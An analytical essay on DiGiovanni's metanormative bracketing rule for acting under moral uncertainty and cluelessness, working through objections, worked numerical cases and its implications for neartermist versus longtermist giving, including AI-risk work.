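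A drawback of this scoring method is that adding an option can change which of the others the rule requires. If only b and c are available, b dominates c and the rule requires b. If a is added, the rule requires c, even though a scores worst of the three. DiGiovanni offers this method as one example and is open to others, but any replacement would also need a way to break circles.

The scores exist only if every pair of surviving actions has a unique maximal bracket-set, that set gives a numerical lead, and all the leads share a scale. Many real choices will fail one of these conditions, since views like "follow your conscience" are not numerical. In those cases the rule only forbids covered actions.

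### MacAskill's objection to tiebreaking

DiGiovanni adapted the circle from an objection in William MacAskill's *The Infectiousness of Nihilism* (2013). MacAskill was objecting to a simpler principle, *Dominance over Theories*, under which you should choose one action over another if some of your theories favour the first and none favours the second.

In MacAskill's case, populations A and C contain the same people, who are much better off on average in C but more equal in A. Population B contains entirely different people, with the same average welfare as A and slightly less equality. You have 1% credence in an egalitarian theory that ranks A above B and B above C, and 99% credence in a person-affecting theory that can compare only populations made up of the same people. The person-affecting theory ranks C above A, and the difference between them is 100 times as large on this theory as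 on the egalitarian one.

C should clearly rank above A. But Dominance over Theories ranks A above B and B above C, because the person-affecting theory does not rank the options in either pair. We can therefore rank C above A as well only if we accept a cycle.

Under metanormative bracketing, the pairwise comparisons still form a cycle, but the cycle does not determine which option is chosen. The comparison between A and C takes both theories into account, so C wins by a large margin, and the scoring step preserves that margin. This answers the objection that tiebreaking must ignore stakes when there are more than two options.

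MacAskill also argued that circles are a theoretical drawback, and that tiebreaking is too poorly motivated to justify accepting it. The reasoning behind tiebreaking fails in other cases. Suppose Abraham's welfare in successive periods is 1, 2, 3 and 4. Bethenel is born one period later and has 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Abraham is better off whenever both are alive. Suppose also that we cannot compare them when only one exists. Tiebreaking over times then implies that Abraham has the better life, although Bethenel's has more total welfare, a higher average and a higher peak.

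Bracketing handles this example better than simple tiebreaking does. It starts from the largest set that permits a comparison and uses smaller sets only when larger ones give no answer, so if we can compare the two lives as wholes, that comparison stands. This is a better motivation than the one MacAskill was criticising, but it doesn't remove the circles.

*Rejecting Supererogationism* (Tarsney 2018) describes a second case from MacAskill, in which each of three theories can compare only one pair of options. The first theory prefers O to P, the second prefers P to Q, and the third prefers Q to O. Bracketing produces a cycle here too, and if the theories share no scale, it permits all three options.

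Tarsney would avoid circles by setting a theory aside only when it ranks two options as equal in an extended sense: neither is better than the other, and both are better than all the same things and worse than all the same things. Nihilism meets this condition trivially, because on that view nothing is better than anything. The clueless view in the puppy case does not, because encouraging the bystander without the kick is better than kicking on every distribution but incomparable with doing nothing. Tarsney's principle would therefore not let us set the clueless view aside in that case. Bracketing sets aside more views than this principle does, which leads to circles.

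### Why obviously immoral acts should be covered

DiGiovanni argues that the rule always forbids the most obviously immoral acts, as long as some other option is available. Let x be such an act and y any act that is not. Some set of views might perversely favour x, but the non-clueless views that favour y will have more weight. He also thinks it implausible that the stakes are high enough on the perverse views to make up for this. Every maximal bracket-set therefore favours y, so y dominates x.

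Every decent act dominates x, so x can dominate only other immoral acts. Since y dominates those too, y covers x.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption about perverse views, which has to be stronger than it looks, because a perverse view can block the argument without outweighing the others. Suppose the weighted case against kicking is 10 units, and a perverse view's weighted support for it is anywhere from 5 to 20. Net support for kicking then ranges from −5 to 10. The perverse view and its opponents cannot be in the same bracket-set, so they fall into separate maximal ones that disagree. Kicking is no longer dominated, and the rule permits it.

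A view can have this effect without being sadistic. Suppose you move a weight of 0.01 from the clueless view to impartial consequentialism with precise credences, and your credence that the bystander's extra work would raise extinction risk is 0.45. Kicking then has an expected value of +99 on that view, which contributes 0.99 to the total. Consequentialist bracketing contributes −0.05. Unless the kick is at least 19 units worse according to conscience, on the same scale, the non-clueless views together favour kicking. If the only alternative is doing nothing, the rule would require kicking.

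DiGiovanni could reply that such speculative estimates do not really carry stakes of that size. Another reply doesn't depend on how we compare the scales. It takes only one alternative to cover an act, and a view that favours kicking for its effect on the bystander will favour gentler ways of producing that effect even more. On the precise view, encouraging the bystander is 1 unit better than kicking, so it beats doing nothing by more than kicking does. Conscience and consequentialist bracketing also rank encouragement above kicking. So encouragement covers kicking, even if doing nothing does not. This version of the argument is safer, though it depends on the gentler option being available.

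Views with infinite stakes are harder for bracketing to handle. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Doug can save ten people by telling a lie. He has 99% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in an absolutist theory on which lying is infinitely wrong. Maximising expected choiceworthiness forbids the lie, however small his credence in the absolutist theory. If Doug also gives some credence to a theory on which failing to save the ten is infinitely wrong, the calculation has no defined result. Bracketing would put the two absolutist theories in separate maximal bracket-sets and permit either act. A theory that gives cruelty infinite value could make cruelty permissible in the same way.

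MacAskill and colleagues reply that tiny probabilities of enormous value cause trouble for decision theory in general, and that whatever solves the problem for empirical uncertainty will probably solve it here. That is fair, but it means the guarantee against immoral acts is only as reliable as the base rule. A base rule that limits how much any one view can contribute would protect the guarantee, but the limit would also make the rule less sensitive to stakes.

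### Why the units are normative views

The problem with consequentialist bracketing was that there was no good way to divide up consequences. DiGiovanni thinks the metanormative version has a natural unit, the normative view. Someone who is morally uncertain is deciding between ways of comparing actions, and a normative view is one such way, unlike a particular future person or a region of space and time.

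This blocks an obvious attempt to bring the cluelessness back by arguing that the clueless view contains a strong reason to kick the puppy, since kicking could greatly benefit people in the far future. That possibility is only one consideration within the view, and the view as a whole does not favour kicking.

The choice of unit makes a large difference. Suppose we split the clueless view into two precise ones, each with a weight of 0.45. One uses a credence of 0.2 that the bystander's work raises extinction risk, and the other uses 0.7. Kicking is worth +599 on the first and −401 on the second, so their weighted sum favours kicking by 0.45(599 − 401) = 89.1. To overturn this, the kick would have to be nearly 1,800 units worse according to conscience. But someone who accepts the clueless view accepts neither precise view, because choosing either credence would be arbitrary.

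A commenter on DiGiovanni's post questioned whether the line between normative and empirical uncertainty deserves this much importance. Someone could be certain of their principles but unsure what those principles imply, because they don't know whether long-run effects dominate and leave them clueless, or whether the effects of their acts wash out within a century, so that what they should do depends on near-term effects. This uncertainty is empirical, so the rule does not let them set the first possibility aside and act on the second. The commenter found that somewhat arbitrary. DiGiovanni agreed that it is fair to be suspicious of giving normative views a special status, but still found his reasons for doing so persuasive.

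### Indeterminate reasons and absent reasons

The clueless view does not rank kicking the puppy above or below leaving it alone. DiGiovanni infers that the view gives no reason to choose either option. One could instead conclude that it gives an indeterminate reason, which might be very strong in either direction. In that case, we should not ignore it.

Brian Hedden made a similar argument in 2024 against *Super-Strong Pareto*, the principle that one option is better overall if it is better for someone and not worse for anyone, even if the options are incomparable for some people. Hedden argues that when two options are incomparable for one person, the reasons on each side do not exactly balance. In his words, which Kollin and colleagues quote, "there was no tie to be broken," so a further reason from someone else's welfare need not make one option better overall.

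They reply that Hedden's argument begs the question by assuming a particular model of how reasons combine. They propose instead that a person for whom the comparison is indeterminate provides no reason either way. They accept that this needs a justification, and they appeal to the intuitive verdicts that bracketing gives in cases of cluelessness. Their reply shows that the argument is not decisive, but it won't persuade anyone who doubts those verdicts.

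DiGiovanni replies that metanormative reasoning operates at a different level from ordinary moral reasoning. If a view does not rank one action above another, it has no "complaint" against either, so it should have no weight in that choice. In *Dimensions of Value*, Hedden and Muñoz (2023) criticise a similar argument from the absence of objections, because it would support a version of the Pareto principle that leads to circular rankings. DiGiovanni already accepts that pairwise rankings of actions can be circular, so this criticism has less force against him.

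A more direct problem concerns why options are incomparable. MacAskill distinguishes two sources of incomparability. Under nihilism, options are incomparable because there are no reasons at all. Becoming a lawyer and becoming a clarinettist, by contrast, may be incomparable because there are real reasons on both sides and no way to weigh them. The clueless view is much closer to the second case. It is therefore odd to use the size of the reasons on every other view but only the lack of an overall ranking on this one.

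Suppose the clueless view has a weight of 0.9 and puts a's lead over b anywhere from −1 to 10,000. Another view, with a weight of 0.1, favours b by 1. The combined lead runs from −1 to about 9,000, so the rule drops the clueless view and requires b. If new evidence raised the bottom of the clueless view's range from −1 to 0.2, the combined lead would always be positive and the rule would require a. Such a small change should not reverse the verdict, and Vinding's complaint about maximality also applies here. The problem matters less under radical cluelessness, where the range extends far in both directions, but the rule is meant to apply generally.

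### How finely to divide the views

Even if normative views are the right units, we still have to decide what counts as one view. The same commenter described an intervention that reduces animal suffering in the near term. Antonia divides her views into a longtermist one, which leaves her clueless, and a neartermist one, which favors the intervention, so under bracketing she should go ahead. Nuutti has the same beliefs but divides them differently. He separates out a version of negative utilitarianism, which aims only to reduce suffering, and its precise credences imply that the intervention is bad. He treats everything else as a single view, which leaves him clueless overall, so under bracketing he should not intervene.

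The commenter anticipated the reply that Nuutti's second group has no principles in common and so is not really a view. That reply does not help when both divisions are reasonable. DiGiovanni's appendix gives such a case, which he credits to Kuutti Lappalainen. An engineer, Elena, discovers a dangerous design flaw. She can leak it to the press, which has the best consequences but is disloyal, or report it internally. The table shows how much more choiceworthy leaking is than reporting internally on each view, for two ways of dividing her views.

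| Division | View | Weight | Leaking minus reporting | Weighted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two views | Slightly partial consequentialism | 0.6 | 45 to 200 | 27 to 120 |
| Two views | Virtue ethics | 0.4 | −70 | −28 |
| Four views | Impartial consequentialism | 0.3 | 100 to 300 | 30 to 90 |
| Four views | Partial consequentialism | 0.3 | −10 to 100 | −3 to 30 |
| Four views | Virtue ethics, honesty first | 0.2 | −40 | −8 |
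| Four views | Virtue ethics, loyalty first | 0.2 | −100 | −20 |

Both divisions give the same overall range, from −1 to 92, so the two acts are incomparable on the full set of views. In the division into two views, consequentialism and virtue ethics each form a maximal bracket-set. They favor different acts, so Elena may do either.

With four views, there are three maximal bracket-sets, each containing impartial consequentialism and two of the others. When the other two are partial consequentialism and honesty-first virtue ethics, the lowest total is 30 − 3 − 8 = 19. It is 7 with partial consequentialism and loyalty-first virtue ethics, and 2 with the two kinds of virtue ethics. The total for the three views without impartial consequentialism ranges from −31 to 2, so they are not a bracket-set. All three maximal bracket-sets favour leaking, and reporting internally is forbidden.

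The verdict changes because we split consequentialism. If we split only virtue ethics, its two halves still form a maximal bracket-set against leaking, and both acts remain permissible. If we split only consequentialism, the impartial half can join virtue ethics in a bracket-set that favours leaking by at least 2. Virtue ethics then no longer forms a maximal bracket-set on its own, so nothing blocks the verdict for leaking.

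Elena's beliefs, total weights and overall range are the same in each case, so it is hard to see why her obligations should change. DiGiovanni leaves the question of how serious this problem is in general to future work. He maintains that the verdict on obviously immoral acts does not depend on the division, which is plausible when all the non-clueless views agree. Elena's views, however, conflict. Under a later proposal to require agreement across all reasonable divisions, either act would be permissible for her.

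## What the rule says about near-term causes, the far future and AI risk

Metanormative bracketing matters in practice mainly for choosing between good causes, since most people already agree that acts like kicking puppies are wrong. DiGiovanni tentatively thinks the rule plausibly supports *neartermism*, which prioritizes those alive now and soon, over *longtermism*, which prioritizes effects on the far future. But he allows that someone could reasonably use the same rule to reach the opposite conclusion.

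### How a view with little weight can decide

The argument starts from the ordinary judgement that if you can save either one drowning child or two, you should save two, even at a greater sacrifice to yourself. DiGiovanni suggests that if you stand by this while admitting that you are clueless about the total consequences, you probably give some weight to consequentialist bracketing. Even a small weight can be enough to decide the choice, because metanormative bracketing sets aside the view that leaves you clueless.

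In the repaired donation case, the malaria gift's lead over the wish gift ranges from −66 to 24 on the clueless view. Consequentialist bracketing sets aside future generations, which gives a lead of 9. If the clueless view has a weight of 0.9 and consequentialist bracketing has a weight of 0.05, their combined lead ranges from −58.95 to 22.05, so the gifts are incomparable on the two views together. Consequentialist bracketing alone gives the malaria gift a weighted lead of 0.45, which decides the choice unless another view counts against that gift.

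Rules such as "be honest" seldom favor one reputable charity over another, so the case for near-term causes depends heavily on consequentialist bracketing. But DiGiovanni himself doubts that the best-motivated versions of that approach give guidance, and metanormative bracketing would exclude any version that doesn't, just as it excludes the clueless view. The argument therefore requires placing some weight on a less well-motivated version that does give guidance.

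### The case against longtermism

Kollin and colleagues direct their argument at *strong longtermism*, which Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defended in a 2021 working paper. On this view, far-future effects matter most in determining which options are best and what we ought to do. If our credences are precise, even a tiny chance of improving the future has enormous expected value because the future is so large. But strong longtermism leaves us unable to say what to do if our credences are very imprecise. Bracketing then favours the near term, where we generally have a better idea of which act is better for people.

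Longtermists often answer by pointing to *lock-in* events, after which the future would be much easier to predict, such as human extinction or the creation of a benevolent superintelligence that guarantees a flourishing civilisation. But we can know which of these outcomes is better without knowing which of our acts makes it more likely. In examples that Kollin and colleagues take from Simon Friederich, cutting nuclear arsenals might weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely, and research on new pathogens might help someone build a bioweapon. Unawareness adds to the difficulty, since there is no principled way to decide how much probability to give to possibilities nobody has thought of.

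Greaves and MacAskill considered imprecision and were not persuaded. They doubt that any reasonable credal set includes a distribution on which work on AI risk saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100, though they are less sure of this than that 0.001 would be unreasonable as a precise estimate. Kollin and colleagues think even this qualified confidence is unjustified.

The figure is equivalent to saving one life per $100,000, whereas malaria nets save a life for a few thousand dollars. So the bound alone would not show that AI work does more good than nets. But it would exclude every probability distribution on which AI work does harm overall, and the case for cluelessness depends on including some of those. Stories about how AI work could backfire show only that harm is possible, which a longtermist can accept. Defenders of cluelessness need a further argument to show that excluding a negative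 expected value would be arbitrary.

*Quotes*, a collection of DiGiovanni's short forum notes, includes examples about AI. Holden Karnofsky says that a technique for stopping AI systems from scheming could displace a better one, or make people think the problem is closer to being solved than it is. Helen Toner says that having only a small number of AI companies would make them easier to coordinate and regulate, but would also concentrate a very powerful technology in a few hands. Rob Wiblin says that similarly well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2, and that the better policy depends on how this risk compares with the risk from concentrated power. DiGiovanni doubts that anyone can weigh such effects precisely enough to say whether an intervention is good in expectation.

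Better theories might narrow the range. In *AMA* (2026), Tremlett and DiGiovanni's question-and-answer session on the forum, Ben West asked whether we would still be clueless about building an AI safety movement if we had a good theory of movements that try to shape transformative technologies. DiGiovanni suspects we would, because accuracy about the next few years might not carry over to the far future, and a theory that avoided this problem would have to capture an extremely complex set of factors. He thinks that advanced AI might eventually help, and that recent progress has already put us in a slightly better position to reason about the far future.

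West also questioned the historical evidence. In West's experience, effective altruists today mostly discuss more precise versions of the considerations they knew about in 2016. DiGiovanni answered that people can know about a risk in outline and still underrate it because they have not seen the specific ways it could arise. This is fair in some cases, but it makes the historical evidence harder to interpret, since an ordinary misjudgement of a known risk then also counts as evidence of unawareness.

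### Whether the larger stakes should win

Metanormative bracketing drops only the views on which the options are incomparable. The options are comparable on a longtermist view with precise credences, so that view stays in, and the stakes are far higher on it than on any neartermist view. Arbitrary credences would not be a reason to exclude it, because the rule also counts conscience and an unfinished version of consequentialist bracketing, which are somewhat arbitrary too.

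Suppose a longtermist view with a weight of 0.01 rates a gift to AI safety a million units above one to malaria nets. Consequentialist bracketing, with a weight of 0.05, favours the nets by 10 units. On a common scale, AI safety leads by 10,000 − 0.5 = 9,999.5. The nets would win only if we counted the longtermist stakes at less than 1/20,000 of their full size.

DiGiovanni replies that we cannot take these numbers at face value. Both describe expected welfare, but they rest on different kinds of reasons, which he thinks we have to examine before comparing choiceworthiness. He draws a loose analogy with two 50% credences, one that a fair coin will land heads and one that AI will disempower humanity. The reasons for the first are much stronger.

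He considers three possible grounds for longtermism and finds all of them weak:

- **Precise credences.** Perhaps we ought to have precise credences, and on those the longtermist act has the higher expected value. He and Clifton have argued that the intuitions in favour of precision are confused, so he doubts that such credences provide strong reasons for action.
- **Moderate imprecision.** Our credences might be narrow enough to favour the longtermist act, or we might combine the whole range into one verdict, as Vinding proposes. DiGiovanni thinks this has to rely on intuitions about the consequences themselves, and that we are still clueless once we have taken those into account.
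- **Direct intuition.** The longtermist act may simply seem to have better consequences. But a bare intuition does not weigh up the consequences, so it does not carry their stakes. If we treat it as evidence about them, we are back to an imprecise estimate.

He finds the reasons for consequentialist bracketing more compelling. He expects that, on reflection, he would endorse giving no weight to consequences he is clueless about. This is also an intuition, but it is about how to decide, while the longtermist's is about what will happen, so he can consistently trust one more than the other.

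The reply shows that a common scale is an assumption, but rejecting that assumption does not by itself lead to neartermism. If the base rule cannot combine the two views, they fall into separate maximal bracket-sets that favour different gifts, and the rule permits either gift. To show that the rule requires giving to the nets, DiGiovanni needs a way of combining the views that favours the neartermist one. He says the comparison should be qualitative but gives no method for making it.

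A longtermist can also object that poor grounds are a reason to give a view less weight, and that the weight of 0.01 already reflects them. DiGiovanni says he finds the neartermist reasons stronger even with the weights held fixed. But maximising expected choiceworthiness accounts for doubts about a view by lowering its weight, without changing its stakes. On a view with precise credences, a 50% chance justifies the same bet whether it concerns a coin or AI. If we shrink that view's stakes because its credences are poorly grounded, we are judging it by a standard that is inconsistent with it.

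In his puppy example, DiGiovanni puts the clueless view and consequentialist bracketing on a single scale of expected welfare. He only assumes that they share this scale, but a longtermist could reasonably ask why a view with precise credences about the same welfare should be measured on a different one. His reply turns the dispute into one about how to compare views, and there is no agreed method for that. The reply will appeal to people who already share his doubts about precision, but it gives a committed longtermist little reason to switch.

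### Choosing a career and advising a friend

DiGiovanni thinks the verdict may vary between decisions. If you are choosing a career, working on a longtermist cause could mean giving up a great deal of near-term good, which counts strongly against it under consequentialist bracketing. He concludes that the rule at least permits the near-term career. This claim is weaker than neartermism, and it holds even if the two views have no common scale.

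He thinks that if a friend on the safety team at an AI lab urgently needs strategic advice, the rule requires you to give the advice your longtermist views recommend. A lot is at stake on those views, and spending some time thinking about the question usually sacrifices little near-term good. If consequentialist bracketing implies nothing about what the friend should do, your longtermist views can determine the advice, however little weight they have.

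In the judges' comments that Aldred and Tremlett published, Clifton illustrates his objection to Thornley's rule with someone who works for a relatively responsible AI lab. Staying might be uniquely best on one distribution in the credal set but terrible on another, on which the person should leave to push for a pause in AI development. Clifton is reluctant to let such weak support override other plausible normative views.

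If DiGiovanni's friend faced this decision, the clueless view would drop out and any precise longtermist views would remain. Suppose two of them each have a weight of 0.01, and one favours staying by 1,000 units while the other favours leaving by 1,200. If nothing else affects the choice, the rule requires you to recommend leaving, by a margin of 2 units. If the second figure were 900, the rule would require you to recommend staying. DiGiovanni considers estimates like these poorly grounded, yet they determine the advice because no other view opposes them. He could say that weak reasons are better than none, but the friend would need to know how weak they are.

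### AI risk to people alive now

Neartermism does not automatically exclude work on AI risk. A commenter on Clifton's forum post pointed out that many longtermists think AI could well kill people soon, including the people malaria nets protect. Those deaths would still count if we set the far future aside.

A defender of bracketing replied that this is not enough to justify AI safety work. Some available intervention would also have to lower the risk in expectation and do more good than the alternatives for the beneficiaries who still count. The defender doubted that we can identify an intervention that lowers the risk in expectation, because its effects depend on unfamiliar dynamics. Even if we could, the defender expected, with less confidence, that the best animal welfare work would be more cost-effective.

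A rough calculation suggests that the direction of AI risk spending's effect on the probability of extinction matters most, at least in a comparison with malaria nets. If nets save one life per $5,000, then $100 saves 0.02 lives. With eight billion people alive, $100 spent on AI risk would match that if it lowered the probability of near-term human extinction by 2.5 in a trillion. At that rate, a billion dollars would have to lower it by 1 in 40,000. Someone who thinks the danger is substantial and that the work helps could easily believe this.

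The result changes if the credal set also includes distributions on which the work raises the risk. Almost everyone alive then drops out of the comparison, because nobody can say whether the AI gift helps or harms them. The children who would receive the nets stay in, because a net matters far more to them than a minute change in AI risk, so consequentialist bracketing favours the nets. Greaves and MacAskill's disagreement with their critics therefore matters even for someone who cares only about people alive today.

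In an older note in *Quotes*, DiGiovanni says he has seen no compelling estimate that extra spending on AI alignment competes, on neartermist grounds, with work against factory farming or with the charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. The lack of an estimate does not show that alignment work falls short. The calculation above suggests that nets are fairly easy to match, though animal welfare work may be much harder.

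Near-term causes have complicated side effects. People whose lives we save may eat meat, and Clifton stresses that bracketing does not excuse us from considering such effects. DiGiovanni is comfortable supporting research into humane slaughter for invertebrates, which seems unlikely to harm many other animals soon. He is less comfortable with vegan advocacy, because it may increase the number of wild animals that suffer.

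Metanormative bracketing might sometimes help with these conflicts. On a suffering-focused view, Clifton's campaign against animal products is probably optional, because the extra wild animals count as a harm. A classical utilitarian, who also counts happiness, may be clueless about whether wild animals' lives are bad. If so, they would set those animals aside and favour the campaign. DiGiovanni suggests that someone who mostly accepts the suffering-focused view but gives some weight to classical utilitarianism may therefore have a reason to support the campaign.

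### Carrying on as before

If the argument for cluelessness is sound, no impartial reason favours any act, but a person's other values can still guide them. So someone who accepts all this uncertainty but changes nothing may be wrong to think they lose nothing by acting as if the argument were unsound. DiGiovanni argues in his June 2026 summary that it also matters where the argument goes wrong.

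If we may ignore the consequences we are clueless about, we should arguably turn to near-term causes. If we should always form a best guess about total consequences, we should look for interventions that still seem best after considering as many remote effects as possible. And if the argument applies to all but cautious strategies, we might save our resources until we know more. The advice to carry on as before does not settle which of these we should do. He also thinks that people who work on AI risk only because nobody has offered anything better should admit this to themselves, since doing so keeps them open to alternatives.

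One forum commenter took the objection further, arguing that cluelessness never makes another act better than the one you already preferred, so you should still prefer that act whatever credence you give to cluelessness. Another participant replied that the argument for cluelessness casts doubt on the reasons for that preference.

The commenter's reasoning is partly right under metanormative bracketing, which also drops the clueless view and bases the decision on the remaining views. But the rule recommends the original plan only if those views support it, and they may not if the person also gives weight to consequentialist bracketing. If their only other view is longtermism with precise credences, the rule does recommend carrying on as before.

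### Regrouping the views

The verdict for near-term causes also depends on how people divide up their views. Jim Buhler, the commenter who devised the case of Antonia and Nuutti, included a third person, Brian, who shares all of Antonia's beliefs but separates some precise views from her clueless longtermist one. Brian's best guess is that the intervention to help animals is bad on two suffering-focused views and good on classical utilitarianism.

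Suppose the neartermist view has a weight of 0.4 and favours the intervention by 10 units. Antonia sets her longtermist view aside, so the intervention wins by 0.4 × 10 = 4. Brian moves some of the weight Antonia gives that view to three precise longtermist views, each with a weight of 0.1 and stakes of 1,000 units. One favours the intervention and two oppose it. On a common scale, his total is 4 + 100 − 200 = −96, so the rule forbids the intervention.

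Requiring each view to have principles in common rules out Nuutti's miscellaneous group but not Brian's division, because each of his parts is a recognisable view. Ameenah takes up the problem in *Metanormative Bracketing Needs a Rule for How We Slice Up Views*, an entry in the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026). Ameenah credits DiGiovanni with the requirement of common principles, but Buhler suggested it.

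Ameenah would fix the criterion for a legitimate view before looking at any particular choice, and then accept a verdict only if it holds under every legitimate division of the views. Ameenah argues that the ban on obviously immoral acts passes this test, because the non-clueless views condemn puppy-kicking however we divide them. That seems right as long as a gentler alternative is available to cover the act. Ameenah thinks the argument for neartermism fails the test, because DiGiovanni treats longtermism as a single view. Clifton has proposed a decision rule for imprecise probabilities that could in principle favour longtermist acts, and Ameenah says we should count it as a separate view.

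This argument is weak. DiGiovanni examines several grounds for longtermism separately, and he sets Clifton's rule aside because he thinks our beliefs about the far future are too vague for it to apply. If he is right, the options are incomparable on a view based on that rule, so the view would drop out under any division. Brian's case supports Ameenah's conclusion better, because his precise views do yield verdicts.

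Ameenah accepts that the stricter test would settle fewer choices, that it does not show that longtermism is correct, and that the criterion for legitimate views does not pick out a single division. If Antonia's and Brian's divisions are both legitimate, neither verdict on the animal intervention counts, and each of them is free to go ahead with it or not.
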